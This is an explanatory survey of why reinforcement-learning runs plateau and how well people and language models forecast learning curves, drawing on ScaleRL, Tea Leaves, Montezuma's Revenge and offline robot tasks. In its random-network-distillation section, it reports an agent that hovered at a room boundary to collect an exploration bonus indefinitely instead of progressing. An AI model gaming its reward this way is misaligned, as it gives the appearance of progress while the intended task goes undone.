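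The same kind of setting may explain part of the lost coverage that Yue and colleagues blamed on RL in general. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the upper limit on changes in a token's probability raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it, and suggests that these limits could be central to the loss of coverage. Yue and colleagues tested entropy as an explanation by making the trained model's choices more random until its entropy matched the base model's, and coverage improved only slightly. But this is different from preserving variety during training, because randomness added afterward may not bring back a strategy that training has almost eliminated.

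Parts of the training recipe other than entropy can also affect the ceiling. In the ScaleRL study, more precise arithmetic alone raised the fitted ceiling of an early recipe.

### More tasks and more kinds of software

Even with a good recipe, training can run short of tasks, especially when each one takes a lot of work to make. A maths task needs only a problem and an answer, but a task for training an agent to operate a computer needs an instruction, working software in a suitable starting state, and a program that checks the result. An expert can take hours to build one by hand.

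*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automated this work with coding agents. One agent creates the starting state and an example of the finished state. Another writes the checking program without seeing how the first agent produced those states, so the program is less likely to simply test for the first agent's particular steps. The resulting dataset has 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, most of which imitate real web applications.

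Training sets of about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks gave successively higher learning curves. A plateau on the smallest set would therefore have been weak evidence of what the same model could do with more tasks. Increasing the variety of software from 10 environments to 80 also brought gains that more data alone could not match.

On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks, the smaller model rose from 54.5 to 62.1 percent, about level with the untrained version of a model with ten times as many parameters. The larger one rose from 62.2 to 72.6 percent. On WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, they gained only 3.7 and 2.0 points. Some of these gains may not come from RL, because the models first learned from 3,578 successful demonstrations by Claude Sonnet 4.6. That step resembles the distillation that Yue and colleagues found could extend a model's coverage.

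How soon a task supply runs out probably depends more on its variety than on the number of tasks. This may explain why these results differ from those of Tan and colleagues, who could repeat a set of maths problems up to 25 times without clear harm. A large collection of maths problems can cover most of the skills in a maths benchmark, even when the model sees each problem many times. But repeating tasks in a spreadsheet program won't teach an agent how to use an image editor.

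### A better model from two saved checkpoints

A finished run may be able to provide a better score than any on its learning curve. Labs save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training and normally keep the one that scores highest. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, combined two checkpoints from the same run into a new model without further training.

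The SURGE method combines an accurate checkpoint with another that is nearly as accurate but writes shorter answers. It subtracts the pre-RL weights, which leaves only the changes made during training, then breaks the accurate checkpoint's changes into components ordered by size. The combined model keeps the largest components, which account for about 95 percent of the total change measured by its squared size, and takes the rest from the other checkpoint. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this takes about 40 seconds on one GPU.

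On AIME 2024, the combined model scored 54.17 percent, while the best of 19 saved checkpoints scored 50.83. Each model answered every problem four times, so the gap is four correct answers, 65 against 61, and could easily be luck. The broader results are more convincing. The combined model beat the accurate checkpoint on all nine maths benchmarks, by 2.08 points on average, and a second maths model improved on eight of the nine. On HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, a larger model scored 83.7 percent, against 82.8 for its best checkpoint.

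Yang and colleagues chose the 95 percent setting based on the maths experiments, so the coding result is the fairer test of the method, and the gain there is small. They don't claim that every pair of checkpoints will work. Still, training produces one sequence of weights, and the learning curve records only the scores along that sequence, so an accurate forecast of the curve would not include an improvement made by combining weights afterwards.

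### Telling a saturated run from a stalled one

A stalled run has stopped improving with much still to learn, whereas a saturated run has already gained most of what its tasks and reward can provide. Practitioners try to tell them apart by looking at several measurements together, mainly the share of groups with unequal rewards, entropy, answer length, and scores on held-out problems. When the success rate is flat but some reward is still coming in, Verma advises first checking whether the task is too hard for the model and how rare the rewards are. If entropy collapses and then rises sharply, he checks answer length and the spread of rewards.

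A failed run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* shows why one record isn't enough to explain a flat learning curve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8 percent on MATH-500 at step 3,600 and 0.2 percent at step 4,000, and it never recovered. The attempts in most groups now all received the same reward, but the answer lengths were a better clue to the cause. Answers were reaching the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format had dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. The model could no longer finish its answers, so its flat scores near zero weren't evidence of how much maths it could learn.

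Held-out scores can reveal a problem that the training reward doesn't show, but only if the test is large enough. When Verma expanded one test from 36 questions to 500, the models he was comparing ranked differently.

The evidence is less clear for a run in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-8B to predict the position a user of the forum Hacker News would take in a new discussion, given that user's earlier comments. Average accuracy over three runs rose from 21.4 percent to 25.0 percent by step 150, but reached only 25.4 percent by step 300. With 283 validation cases, the gain after step 150 amounts to about one more correct prediction per run.

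The share of groups with useful differences in reward fell from 44.0 percent in the first 50 steps to 40.3 percent in the last 50. That drop seems too small to explain why progress almost stopped, but the share was already low at the start. If each of the eight attempts in a group had an independent 25 percent chance of being right, about 90 percent of groups would contain both right and wrong answers. The actual share was less than half that, which suggests that the model usually made much the same prediction for a person each time, whether right or wrong.

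An accuracy of 25 percent doesn't prove that the run stalled, because nobody knows how predictable people's opinions are from their old comments. But the comments probably held some information the model wasn't using. Without changing the model's weights, the researchers scored every possible position directly and added a separate assessment of how well the person's past comments supported each one. This raised the F1 score, which balances missed positions against false predictions, from 19.27 to 21.83 on a separate test set. The result makes a stall more likely than saturation, but it doesn't show that RL could have made the same gain. Testing that would require changing the recipe or the training tasks and seeing whether accuracy started rising again.

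## Forecasting 682 logged training runs and the work of research agents

Most of the accurate forecasts so far have been for recipes that researchers had tuned carefully or chosen for their stability. The ScaleRL forecast also started from the halfway point of its run. People who train models usually have only a noisy graph of the first few hours when they have to decide whether to let a run continue.

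### Stopping bad runs early

Researchers first automated this decision for hyperparameter searches, in which a program trains many networks with different settings and keeps the best one. According to *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter, 2015), human experts had an advantage because they stopped training a bad network after a few steps, while the programs trained it to the end. Domhan and colleagues combined eleven families of formulas, mostly for curves that rise and level off, and used the start of each run to estimate its chance of eventually beating the best network so far. Their program stopped a run when that chance fell below 5 percent, which made searches on image-recognition tasks about twice as fast.

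Each forecast with the older method took a lot of computation. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network called LC-PFN on 10 million artificial learning curves with their later parts hidden. Given the start of a real curve, LC-PFN estimates a range of likely continuations in less than a tenth of a second, more than 10,000 times faster than the older method. It made searches two to six times as fast on 45 of 53 datasets. It failed on the three datasets of one image benchmark, probably because their learning curves have a bend that none of the artificial curves had. RL curves that start slowly and then speed up have a similar bend.

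Many search programs compare runs partway through training instead of extrapolating their curves. Successive halving trains many networks briefly, drops the worst performers and repeats the process with the rest. Google's Vizier service can stop a run that falls behind the median of earlier runs at the same point. Successive halving assumes that learning curves mostly do not cross, which Adriaensen and colleagues call a crude heuristic. It would probably have dropped the large-batch ScaleRL recipe, which started slowly but had the higher ceiling.

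Outside RL, early training data can predict a run's final result well. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, trained 23,788 small image classifiers for up to 15 epochs, or passes through the data. From the first five epochs and four settings, they predicted final accuracy with an R² between 0.92 and 0.99. But five epochs is a third of a full run, and final accuracies varied widely because the settings ranged from good to bad enough to break training. The study also covers only two image datasets.

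### The Tea Leaves benchmark

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues (not the group that predicted Hacker News users' opinions) published Tea Leaves, a benchmark of 682 public training runs of language models. Of these, 450 are split evenly among pretraining, fine-tuning (in which a model learns from example answers) and RL, and come mostly from large, well-documented projects. The other 232 are fine-tuning and RL runs that 184 authors uploaded to the Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models.

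For each run, a forecaster receives the first 20 percent of the curve, the settings, a description of the experiment and parts of the code. It then predicts the curve at eight later points, the last at the end of the run. The researchers tested eleven language models against LC-PFN and other statistical methods.

Losses and rewards have different units, so the researchers compare each forecast with the simplest one available, a horizontal line at the last observed value. For a single run, the *skill score* is

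S = 1 − (average error of the forecast) / (average error of repeating the last value)

In the first fifth of one pretraining run, the loss fell from 11.21 to 6.79. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 predicted a final loss of 4.98, and the actual loss was 5.14. Its average error over the eight points it predicted was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for repeating 6.79 at every point. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of these errors (0.036), or 0.96. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast worse than repeating the last value scores below 0.

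The score for a group of runs uses the geometric mean of their error ratios, which keeps one very bad forecast from dominating the score. If a forecaster's error is 0.25 times the last-value error on one run and 1.5 times on another, the geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5), or 0.61, and the skill is 1 − 0.61, or 0.39. If a curve never moves after the cut, repeating the last value has no error and the ratio is undefined. This excluded 17 of the 150 RL runs from the scoring. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted no change on 16 of them.

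### Smooth losses and noisy rewards

The table gives skill scores for the two strongest language models and the best curve fitter.

| Forecaster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | RL | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

On the pretraining and fine-tuning runs combined, where every curve measures loss, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and LC-PFN scored 0.62. The difference is within the margin of error, even though LC-PFN is given only the numbers and no information about the experiment. The language models did worse than LC-PFN on the quarter of runs where LC-PFN did best.

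The language models had a clear lead on RL, where 126 of the 150 curves are rewards and the rest are losses. Claude Opus 5's skill of 0.43 means that its error was still 57 percent of that of a horizontal line, compared with 87 percent for LC-PFN.

These results don't contradict the accurate ScaleRL forecasts. The ScaleRL curves averaged many attempts at held-out problems, whereas most of the RL curves in Tea Leaves are raw training rewards. Early in a run, the noise in these rewards can be as large as the trend. The Tea Leaves forecasters also saw only a fifth of each run, compared with half for ScaleRL. On a subset of the RL runs, LC-PFN's error fell from 83 percent of the last-value error to 59 percent when it saw half the run. Dropping the earliest part of the curve, as Khatri and colleagues recommend, made a combination of simple formulas more accurate than the last value instead of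 less. The main comparison did not include their sigmoid law, so it is unclear how well the law would have done.

Some language models predicted too much improvement. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on RL, because it predicted that rewards would keep improving. In about half of its RL forecasts, the predicted curve went outside the full range of the run's actual values. Predicting continued improvement helped only on a group of 30 runs whose rewards did keep rising.

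Curves that levelled off were the hardest to forecast. On the third of RL runs that changed least after the cut, the two strongest models each had about 85 percent of the error of a forecast that repeats the last value. On community reward curves that stayed flat, both models and LC-PFN did worse than a horizontal line. The forecasters tended to predict movement on runs where gains had already stopped, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know when gains will run out.

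### Community runs and collapsing runs

Every method lost most of its skill on the community runs, which are closest to what most people train, and the drop was largest in RL. On the 92 community RL runs, three of the language models had errors between 96 and 104 percent of the error from repeating the last observed value, so they were about as accurate as that baseline. On the other 140 RL runs, their errors were between 55 and 64 percent of the baseline's.

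Sparse logging is part of the reason. Each average used to summarise the start of a run covers a median of 7 logged points in the community runs and 59 in the pretraining and fine-tuning sets. Zhao and colleagues thinned the well-logged curves to the community density, added comparable noise, and fitted the best smooth curve to each, knowing how the run ended. The error of this hindsight fit rose almost to the level in the community runs. But a hindsight fit to the community RL runs still removed about 69 percent of the last-value error, so many of those runs followed a trend that the forecasters couldn't find in the first fifth.

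Runs that collapse are even harder to forecast. The researchers matched each of 100 failed runs with two healthy runs from the same source. The failures included, for example, runs where the reward collapsed or the loss jumped and never recovered. With 2 percent of the planned run left before the failure, the best language models rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 10 percent left, they did so between 61 and 67 percent of the time.

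In a more realistic test, each forecaster checked runs at up to four points and could raise false alarms on at most one in five healthy runs. The best general monitor, a conventional statistical model, caught 41 percent of the failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36 percent. If one run in ten fails, a lab watching 100 runs with the statistical model would catch about four of the ten failures and get false alarms on about 18 healthy runs. A simple threshold on how far the policy had moved from its starting point caught 51 percent, but the researchers had used the same measure to label 38 of the failures.

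Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for warnings in the model's outputs, gradients and saved checkpoints instead. Some evidence supports this. In the collapsed Clip-Cov run, answer lengths were a better clue than the score. Naik and colleagues found that gradient and weight statistics improved their predictions in every setting, though sometimes only negligibly.

### Past runs helped more than extra effort

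Showing the forecaster similar runs brought the largest improvement. The researchers built a database of 1,726 past runs and gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three with the most similar settings. They left out runs from the same sweep (a set of runs that differ only in a few settings). This reduced the model's error on loss curves by 39 percent, while three runs picked at random reduced it by only about 3 percent. With a database of 17 runs, the three closest matches reduced it by about 10 percent.

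A curve-fitting network that received the same three runs did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the benefit probably comes from the past runs. But those runs also made between 11 and 16 percent of the forecasts more than twice as bad.

These tests covered only pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers also trained small language models on past runs, and at first these forecast RL poorly. A model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 918 runs, matched Claude Opus 5 on loss curves, but on RL it did worse than a forecast that repeats the last value. A larger model got worse at RL when the researchers added thousands of runs to its training data, almost all from pretraining. A later version, trained for longer on a set that included 1,349 RL runs, reached a skill of 0.22 on a separate group of RL runs.

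Giving the forecasters a description of the experiment had mixed effects. With the description, settings and code, Claude Opus 5's skill on RL rose from 0.33 to 0.43, but GPT-5.6 Sol's hardly changed. On fine-tuning, the same kind of information made Claude Opus 5's forecasts worse. When it learned that a model would see its training data several times, it expected the model to memorise the data and the loss to fall sharply. In one such run, the loss was 0.625 at the cut and 0.526 at the end. Claude Opus 5 predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the extra information. It was reasonable to expect repetition to lower the loss, but Claude Opus 5 badly overestimated the effect.

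Running the models as agents improved their forecasts little. In one test, the two strongest models could open files, run Python and, in a second version, search the literature and public code. They fitted formulas to the curves much as a researcher would. This cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer. The largest gain in skill was 0.11, for Claude Opus 5 on fine-tuning, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing. In a smaller pilot, no agent revised a forecast after writing it down.

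### A code change that the curve did not yet show

A description should be most useful when something changes after the observed part of the run. To test this, Zhao and colleagues pretrained 72 copies of a small language model for 500 steps each. In half of them, the code froze the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, from step 150. The forecasters saw only the first 100 steps, so the curves could not show the effect.

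The language models then had to predict which of two runs would end with the lower loss. In 36 pairs, the two runs differed only in this code change. Choosing the run that was ahead at step 100 was right 46 percent of the time, and the language models did no better when they saw only the curves. When they also had a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 got all 36 pairs right. In a separate forecast, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

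But freezing always did harm in this experiment, so always predicting that the described change makes a run worse would also have got all 36 right. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which the change helped in half of the pairs. In those pairs, both runs had frozen embeddings from step 50, and one run unfroze them at step 150. GPT-5.6 Sol again got all 36 right and Claude Opus 5 got 35, whereas always predicting harm would get 18.

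The models clearly used knowledge that wasn't in the curves. But the experiment was on pretraining, and the change was of a familiar kind and had a large effect. The researchers had first tried eight other changes, and none improved their tuned recipe by the margin they had set, so they had to create a helpful change by removing a handicap. The experiment doesn't test whether models can recognise an unfamiliar method that improves a good RL recipe, which is a much harder task.

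The researchers also replayed existing sweeps to see whether forecasts could help a lab decide which runs to finish. A forecaster only needs to rank the runs correctly to do this, even if its predicted scores are all wrong. On ten pretraining sweeps, finishing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first gave nearly the best result in each sweep. Researchers who instead kept the runs with the best scores so far would have needed more runs to get equally close, and GPT-5.6 Sol's choices used 34 to 43 percent less compute.

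The forecasts brought no such saving in RL. In one group of six sweeps, the run that led after 20 percent of training was almost always the best at the end, so a forecast could hardly improve on picking the leader. In another group of three, the early leader fell short of the best run by 30 percent of the sweep's range on average, and the run GPT-5.6 Sol chose fell short by 37 percent.

### Why the progress of research agents looks like a staircase

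AI research agents also produce progress curves. An agent repeatedly edits a solution, such as a program or a training script, scores each version, and keeps the best one. Its curve plots the best score so far against the hours, dollars or attempts used. The curve never falls and rises only when an attempt beats all earlier ones, so it looks like a staircase with long flat steps and occasional jumps.

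Zhao and colleagues collected these curves from 13 public sources and cut each one off after 5 to 20 percent of the agent's budget. For single runs, no forecaster did better than repeating the last observed value. On the eight sources that publish every attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.11, Claude Opus 5 −0.05 and LC-PFN −0.08, all within the margin of error of zero. Describing the task and the agent's setup to GPT-5.6 Sol raised its error by 27 percent.

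These scores leave out about a hundred cases in which the agent never improved again after the cut, because a forecast that repeats the last value is exactly right in those cases. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a gain in 81 percent of them, Claude Opus 5 in 85 percent, and LC-PFN in 25 percent.

A flat stretch in a learning curve is hard to extrapolate. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of finding an improvement in any given hour, and ten hours remain. It will improve at least once in about 65 percent of runs, but until the first improvement every run produces the same horizontal line. A smooth formula fitted to that line can't be used to predict when a jump will come or how large it will be. Training runs often show a gradual trend in the score because their weights change in small steps, whereas an agent may replace its whole approach in a single attempt.

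Chance matters less over many runs of the same task. Of 30 such agents, about 20 would improve, and the number would rarely be far from that.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they showed the models the first 20 percent of every run of a task at once. Across 100 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 predicted the median final score with skills of 0.33 and 0.34. A statistical method based on the scores already reached did equally well. The language models were better than the statistical methods at ranking tasks by headroom, meaning how much the median score would still rise. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.72 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.69 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.54 for the best statistical method.

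The ranking depended on having several runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's correlation was 0.42 with two runs per task and 0.63 with eight. The ranking also depended on the curves and did not hold when the models saw only a description of each task. The lead over statistical methods is less certain, since 85 of the 100 tasks come from two sources and the best statistical method did about as well as Claude Opus 5 when the cut was at 10 percent.

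A lab could use such a ranking to decide which tasks to give more agent time, but it would be less useful for predicting a breakthrough. Neither language model was clearly better at predicting the best final score among all runs of a task than a forecast that used the best score so far, probably because the final best can depend on a rare jump in a single run.

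## Plateaus that ended with a new method: Montezuma's Revenge and long-horizon tasks

Progress across a whole field of research can also stall until someone finds a better method. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, most agents scored close to zero until 2016, but the best run of 2019 scored about 18 million. More recently, in simulated robot tasks, a thousand times more training data brought almost no improvement until researchers changed how the algorithm handled long tasks.

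### Why the score stayed at zero

The player guides an explorer through a pyramid of 24 rooms full of traps. The player earns no points until the explorer collects a golden key in the first room. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to reach the key the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump clear of an enemy, and climb one more ladder.

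In 2015 DeepMind published DQN (deep Q-network), an agent that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the images on the screen. It explored by occasionally taking a random action instead of the one it rated best. In many games this finds rewards quickly, but in Montezuma's Revenge DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames, or more than five weeks of continuous play.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that even an agent acting at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps. Atari agents usually choose one action every four frames, so a random player would find the key dozens of times in 200 million frames. DQN probably picked it up now and then but learned too little from such rare successes to repeat them.

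### Bonuses for unfamiliar screens

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, gave the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a small problem, a program can simply count how often the agent has been in each situation. In a video game almost no screen repeats exactly, so nearly every count would be zero. The researchers instead trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen, and measured how much that probability rises when the model sees the screen once more. If ρ is the probability before and ρ′ the probability after, the *pseudo-count* is

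N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A rise from 1 percent to 1.98 percent gives a pseudo-count of 1, so the screen is nearly new. A rise from 1 percent to 1.0099 percent gives a pseudo-count of 100. The bonus was 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. It is 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 at 100.

After 50 million frames, the agent had explored 15 rooms, while the same agent without the bonus had explored 2. Its average score was 2,461 after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, which is half the number of frames used to train DQN. One run consistently scored 6,600. The agent had no demonstrations and no access to the game's memory, and the emulator repeated some of its actions at random so that it could not succeed by memorising a sequence of actions.

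How well the bonus worked depended on the learning algorithm. Bellemare and colleagues also changed how DQN learned from past rewards, and without that change performance soon deteriorated. When they added the bonus to a different algorithm, A3C, the average score after 200 million frames was only 142.5, or 1,127 when losing a life did not end the episode.

Progress then stalled again. Over the next two years several groups matched the pseudo-count results, but according to Burda and colleagues none exceeded them without outside help. Some groups trained agents on recordings of expert play and reached expert scores. These recordings remove most of the difficulty because they lead the agent to the rewards. Those experiments also left out the random action repeats that prevent memorisation.

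### Random network distillation, 2018

Burda and colleagues found a simpler way to measure novelty. In random network distillation (RND), a network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers for the screens the agent has seen. Its predictions are less accurate on new screens than on familiar ones, so its error can serve as the bonus.

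RND averaged 8,152 points after about 2 billion frames, above the human average of 4,753. In one longer run, it visited all 24 rooms and finished the first level once, scoring 17,500. RND used no demonstrations and did not read the game's memory, and the emulator again repeated actions at random.

The researchers compared RND with an older bonus that rewards errors in predicting the next screen. They kept everything else the same and expected similar results, except where an agent could exploit randomness in the game. The agent with the older bonus averaged 400 points, about a twentieth of RND's score. It had learned to hover at the boundary between two rooms, where random repeats of its actions made it impossible to predict which room would appear next, so it could keep collecting the bonus indefinitely. The researchers knew about this weakness in advance, but the size of the gap would have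 been hard to guess from descriptions of the two methods.

### Go-Explore, 2019 to 2021

A novelty bonus fades as a place becomes familiar, so an agent may stop visiting the edge of the area it has explored before it finds what lies beyond. The algorithm in *Go-Explore* (2019) records the places it has reached and deliberately returns to them.

The first phase needs no neural network. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020), which applies the algorithm to a different problem, describes this phase as a biased random tree search. The program groups similar situations into cells and stores the best route found so far to each one. It picks a cell, returns to exactly that situation, and explores from there. It adds any new cell it reaches to the list, and if it reaches a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the stored route. In the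 second phase, a neural network learns to play without following a fixed script by imitating the best routes, which come from the program's own search rather than from human demonstrations.

Returning exactly to an earlier situation requires a game that behaves the same way every time, or an emulator that can restore a saved state. Go-Explore had this advantage, which RND and the pseudo-count agent lacked, and it averaged 43,763 points. Its average rose to 666,474 when the researchers also supplied domain knowledge by defining cells in terms of the level, room, number of keys held and explorer's rough position.

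| Year | Method | Average score | Help beyond the screen and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DQN | 0 | None |
| 2016 | Pseudo-counts | 3,439 | None |
| 2018 | PPO, no bonus | 2,497 | None |
| 2018 | RND | 8,152 | None |
| 2019 | Go-Explore | 43,763 | Return to earlier game states |
| 2019 | Go-Explore with domain knowledge | 666,474 | The same, plus hand-chosen features |

The follow-up paper, *First return, then explore* (2020), appeared in *Nature* in 2021. It added a version that learns to return to a cell by playing its way there, so it doesn't need to restore saved states. It also reported scores far above the human record of 1.2 million. Reaching those scores first required fixing a bug. The game's score rolls over to zero at 1 million, and the emulator treated this as a loss of a million points. Without the fix, agents could well have levelled off just below 1 million for a reason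 unrelated to exploration.

Researchers still use the game as a test. In July 2026, *TopoExplore* (2026) compared a new exploration method with Go-Explore, using Go-Explore's hand-chosen cells and no random repeats. It reports that Go-Explore needed 57.6 million frames to solve the first level with domain knowledge. DQN scored nothing after more than three times as many frames, although it had none of that help.

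### A method's ceiling and a task's limit

In 2015, DQN's flat learning curve on Montezuma's Revenge was evidence that more training with DQN would not help. It had almost no bearing on whether the game was out of reach for RL, because every point on the curve came from an agent that explored in the same way.

People could score thousands of points in Montezuma's Revenge using only the screen and the controls, so a policy that did the same had to exist. A forecaster who knew this could be confident that DQN's plateau was far below the highest possible score, without knowing who would close the gap or how. Forecasters don't have this evidence for a task that no person or program has ever done, and a flat learning curve can't show whether a higher score is possible.

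As with the Craftax record, even the narrower conclusion depends on what counts as the same method. Burda and colleagues also trained PPO without a novelty bonus. It averaged 2,497 points after about ten times as many frames as DQN used, and they note that several other agents without special exploration methods reliably reached about 2,500. More experience and better standard algorithms were therefore enough to raise scores above zero, but not much beyond 2,500. It is unclear whether the original DQN would have done the same with as many frames.

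A rising curve would also have been a poor guide. RND averaged 7,570 points after 1.6 billion frames with 32 parallel copies of the game, and 10,070 after 16 billion frames with 1,024 copies. If each further tenfold increase in frames had also raised the score by a third, reaching Go-Explore's 43,763 would have taken more than 100,000 times those 16 billion frames. A forecast from two points is very rough, but no plausible extrapolation would have predicted a fourfold jump within three months.

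### A billion transitions and no improvement

The second case concerns *offline RL*, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try anything out during training. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether standard methods could solve hard tasks given enough data. They used four simulated tasks: moving eight cubes with a robot arm, two versions of a button puzzle in which the arm has to set the lights to a given pattern, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. For each task they generated up to 1 billion transitions, each recording a single step as a situation, an action and what happened next. Earlier studies had typically used about 1 million.

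None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four scored zero on the eight-cube task at every data size. The table gives success rates, in percent, on the 20-button puzzle. SAC+BC is a standard actor-critic method that also penalises actions unlike those in the data. The other two columns show methods with a shorter horizon, which Park and colleagues tried next.

| Transitions | SAC+BC | n-step SAC+BC | SHARSA |
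|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 million | 19 | 40 | 95 |
| 100 million | 19 | 71 | 96 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 71 | 96 |

SAC+BC plateaued just below 20 percent because it learned to reach only one of the test's five goals. It reached that goal most of the time and never reached the other four, however much data it had.

Park and colleagues tested whether more effort with the same method would help, which a flat curve alone cannot show. Using the full billion transitions, they tried networks of up to 591 million parameters, a different architecture, more expressive policies, larger ensembles, extra regularisation, lower learning rates, slower target updates, larger batches and five times as much training. Some changes improved results on the maze or on one or two other tasks, but none came close to solving the problem in general. The researchers concede that a still larger network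 might do better, though the largest they tried took eight days to train.

They also checked that the data were good enough. The same algorithms did well on easier versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons, using data from the same scripts, so it was more likely that the length of the harder tasks was the problem.

### Errors that build up over a long task

Many RL algorithms learn a value Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. They usually train it by *temporal-difference learning*, which moves each estimate towards the next reward plus the estimate for the following step:

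Q(s₀, a₀) → r₀ + Q(s₁, a₁)

If the estimate on the right is wrong, the one on the left inherits the error. The situation before that inherits it in turn, along with any new error, so mistakes can add up all the way back from the goal. An n-step update adds up n real rewards before it relies on an estimate:

Q(s₀, a₀) → r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + Q(sₙ, aₙ)

Suppose each update adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction. Over a 4,096-step task, the first estimate would be off by about 410 with one-step updates and by 6.4 with 64-step updates.

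To test this in practice, Park and colleagues built an artificial combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 positions. The right action at each position moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The correct values are known exactly, so the researchers could measure the true error. As the lock grew longer, the one-step algorithm's success rate fell faster than that of the 64-step algorithm. Its estimates were also much further from the correct values, and the error grew with distance from the goal. Yet the two algorithms had similar training errors, which didn't reveal the problem because training error only measures whether neighbouring estimates agree with each other. Larger networks and lower learning rates did little to fix the problem.

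Choosing actions over a long horizon is a separate problem. Even with perfect value estimates, a policy has to learn which small movement now best helps reach a goal thousands of steps away. In a *hierarchical* policy, one part chooses a nearby subgoal and another chooses actions to reach it.

SHARSA, the researchers' own method, shortens both horizons. One network, trained to imitate the data, proposes 32 subgoals 25 or 50 steps ahead, depending on the task. SHARSA picks the best one using a value estimate trained with n-step updates, and another imitation network chooses the actions to reach it. On the eight-cube task, where every standard method had scored zero, SHARSA reached 36 percent with 100 million transitions.

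The comparison between SAC+BC and its n-step version is the clearest evidence for the diagnosis, because the networks and objectives are otherwise identical. On the maze with 100 million transitions, n-step updates raised the success rate from 36 to 91 percent.

### How much a diagnosis predicts

The robot experiments suggest that new methods may be easier to forecast than they seem, because researchers who understand why progress has stopped know roughly what problem the next method must solve. How useful this partial forecast is depends on how many possible methods it rules out.

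By 2016 researchers knew that agents needed to explore better in Montezuma's Revenge, but this diagnosis was too vague to distinguish RND from the methods that only matched pseudo-counts. Burda and colleagues were more specific about the next obstacle. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The final room is behind two locked doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. They concluded that the agent needed a larger novelty reward for saving its keys.

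Go-Explore got past this obstacle about three months later without using the proposed remedy. It gave no bonus for saving keys. However, the version with domain knowledge used the number of keys to help define each cell, so the program could return to situations in which it still had keys to spare. The diagnosis had correctly identified the obstacle but not the method that would overcome it, and it would have been little help in predicting when that method would arrive. Pseudo-counts had come a little over a year after DQN, and RND more than two years after pseudo-counts.

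Park and colleagues' diagnosis was more specific, and they backed it with a controlled experiment. But they published the diagnosis and the remedy together, so nobody had to forecast the remedy from the diagnosis, and there is no delay between the two to measure. The main techniques were also old, and their paper cites work on hierarchical RL from the 1990s. The field lacked evidence that these techniques mattered so much with large datasets, and researchers would not have found it in their usual experiments. With 1 million transitions, SAC+BC solved 17 percent of the 20-button puzzle, while both shorter-horizon methods in the table solved none.

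Researchers who knew that the horizon was the problem still didn't know which horizon to shorten. On the 20-button puzzle, n-step updates scored 71 percent with a billion transitions, while a hierarchical policy trained only by imitation scored 5 percent. On the eight-cube task, the n-step method scored zero and the same kind of hierarchical policy scored 27 percent.

The new methods also plateau. On the larger puzzle, with 24 buttons, no method reached the fifth goal with any amount of data. On the eight-cube task, SHARSA's success rate fell from 36 to 21 percent when the data grew from 100 million to 1 billion transitions. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect limits. If an algorithm learns only from fixed-length segments, good and bad policies can become impossible to tell apart, even in simple problems with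 unlimited data. For example, two corridors might look the same for fifty steps although only one leads to the exit.

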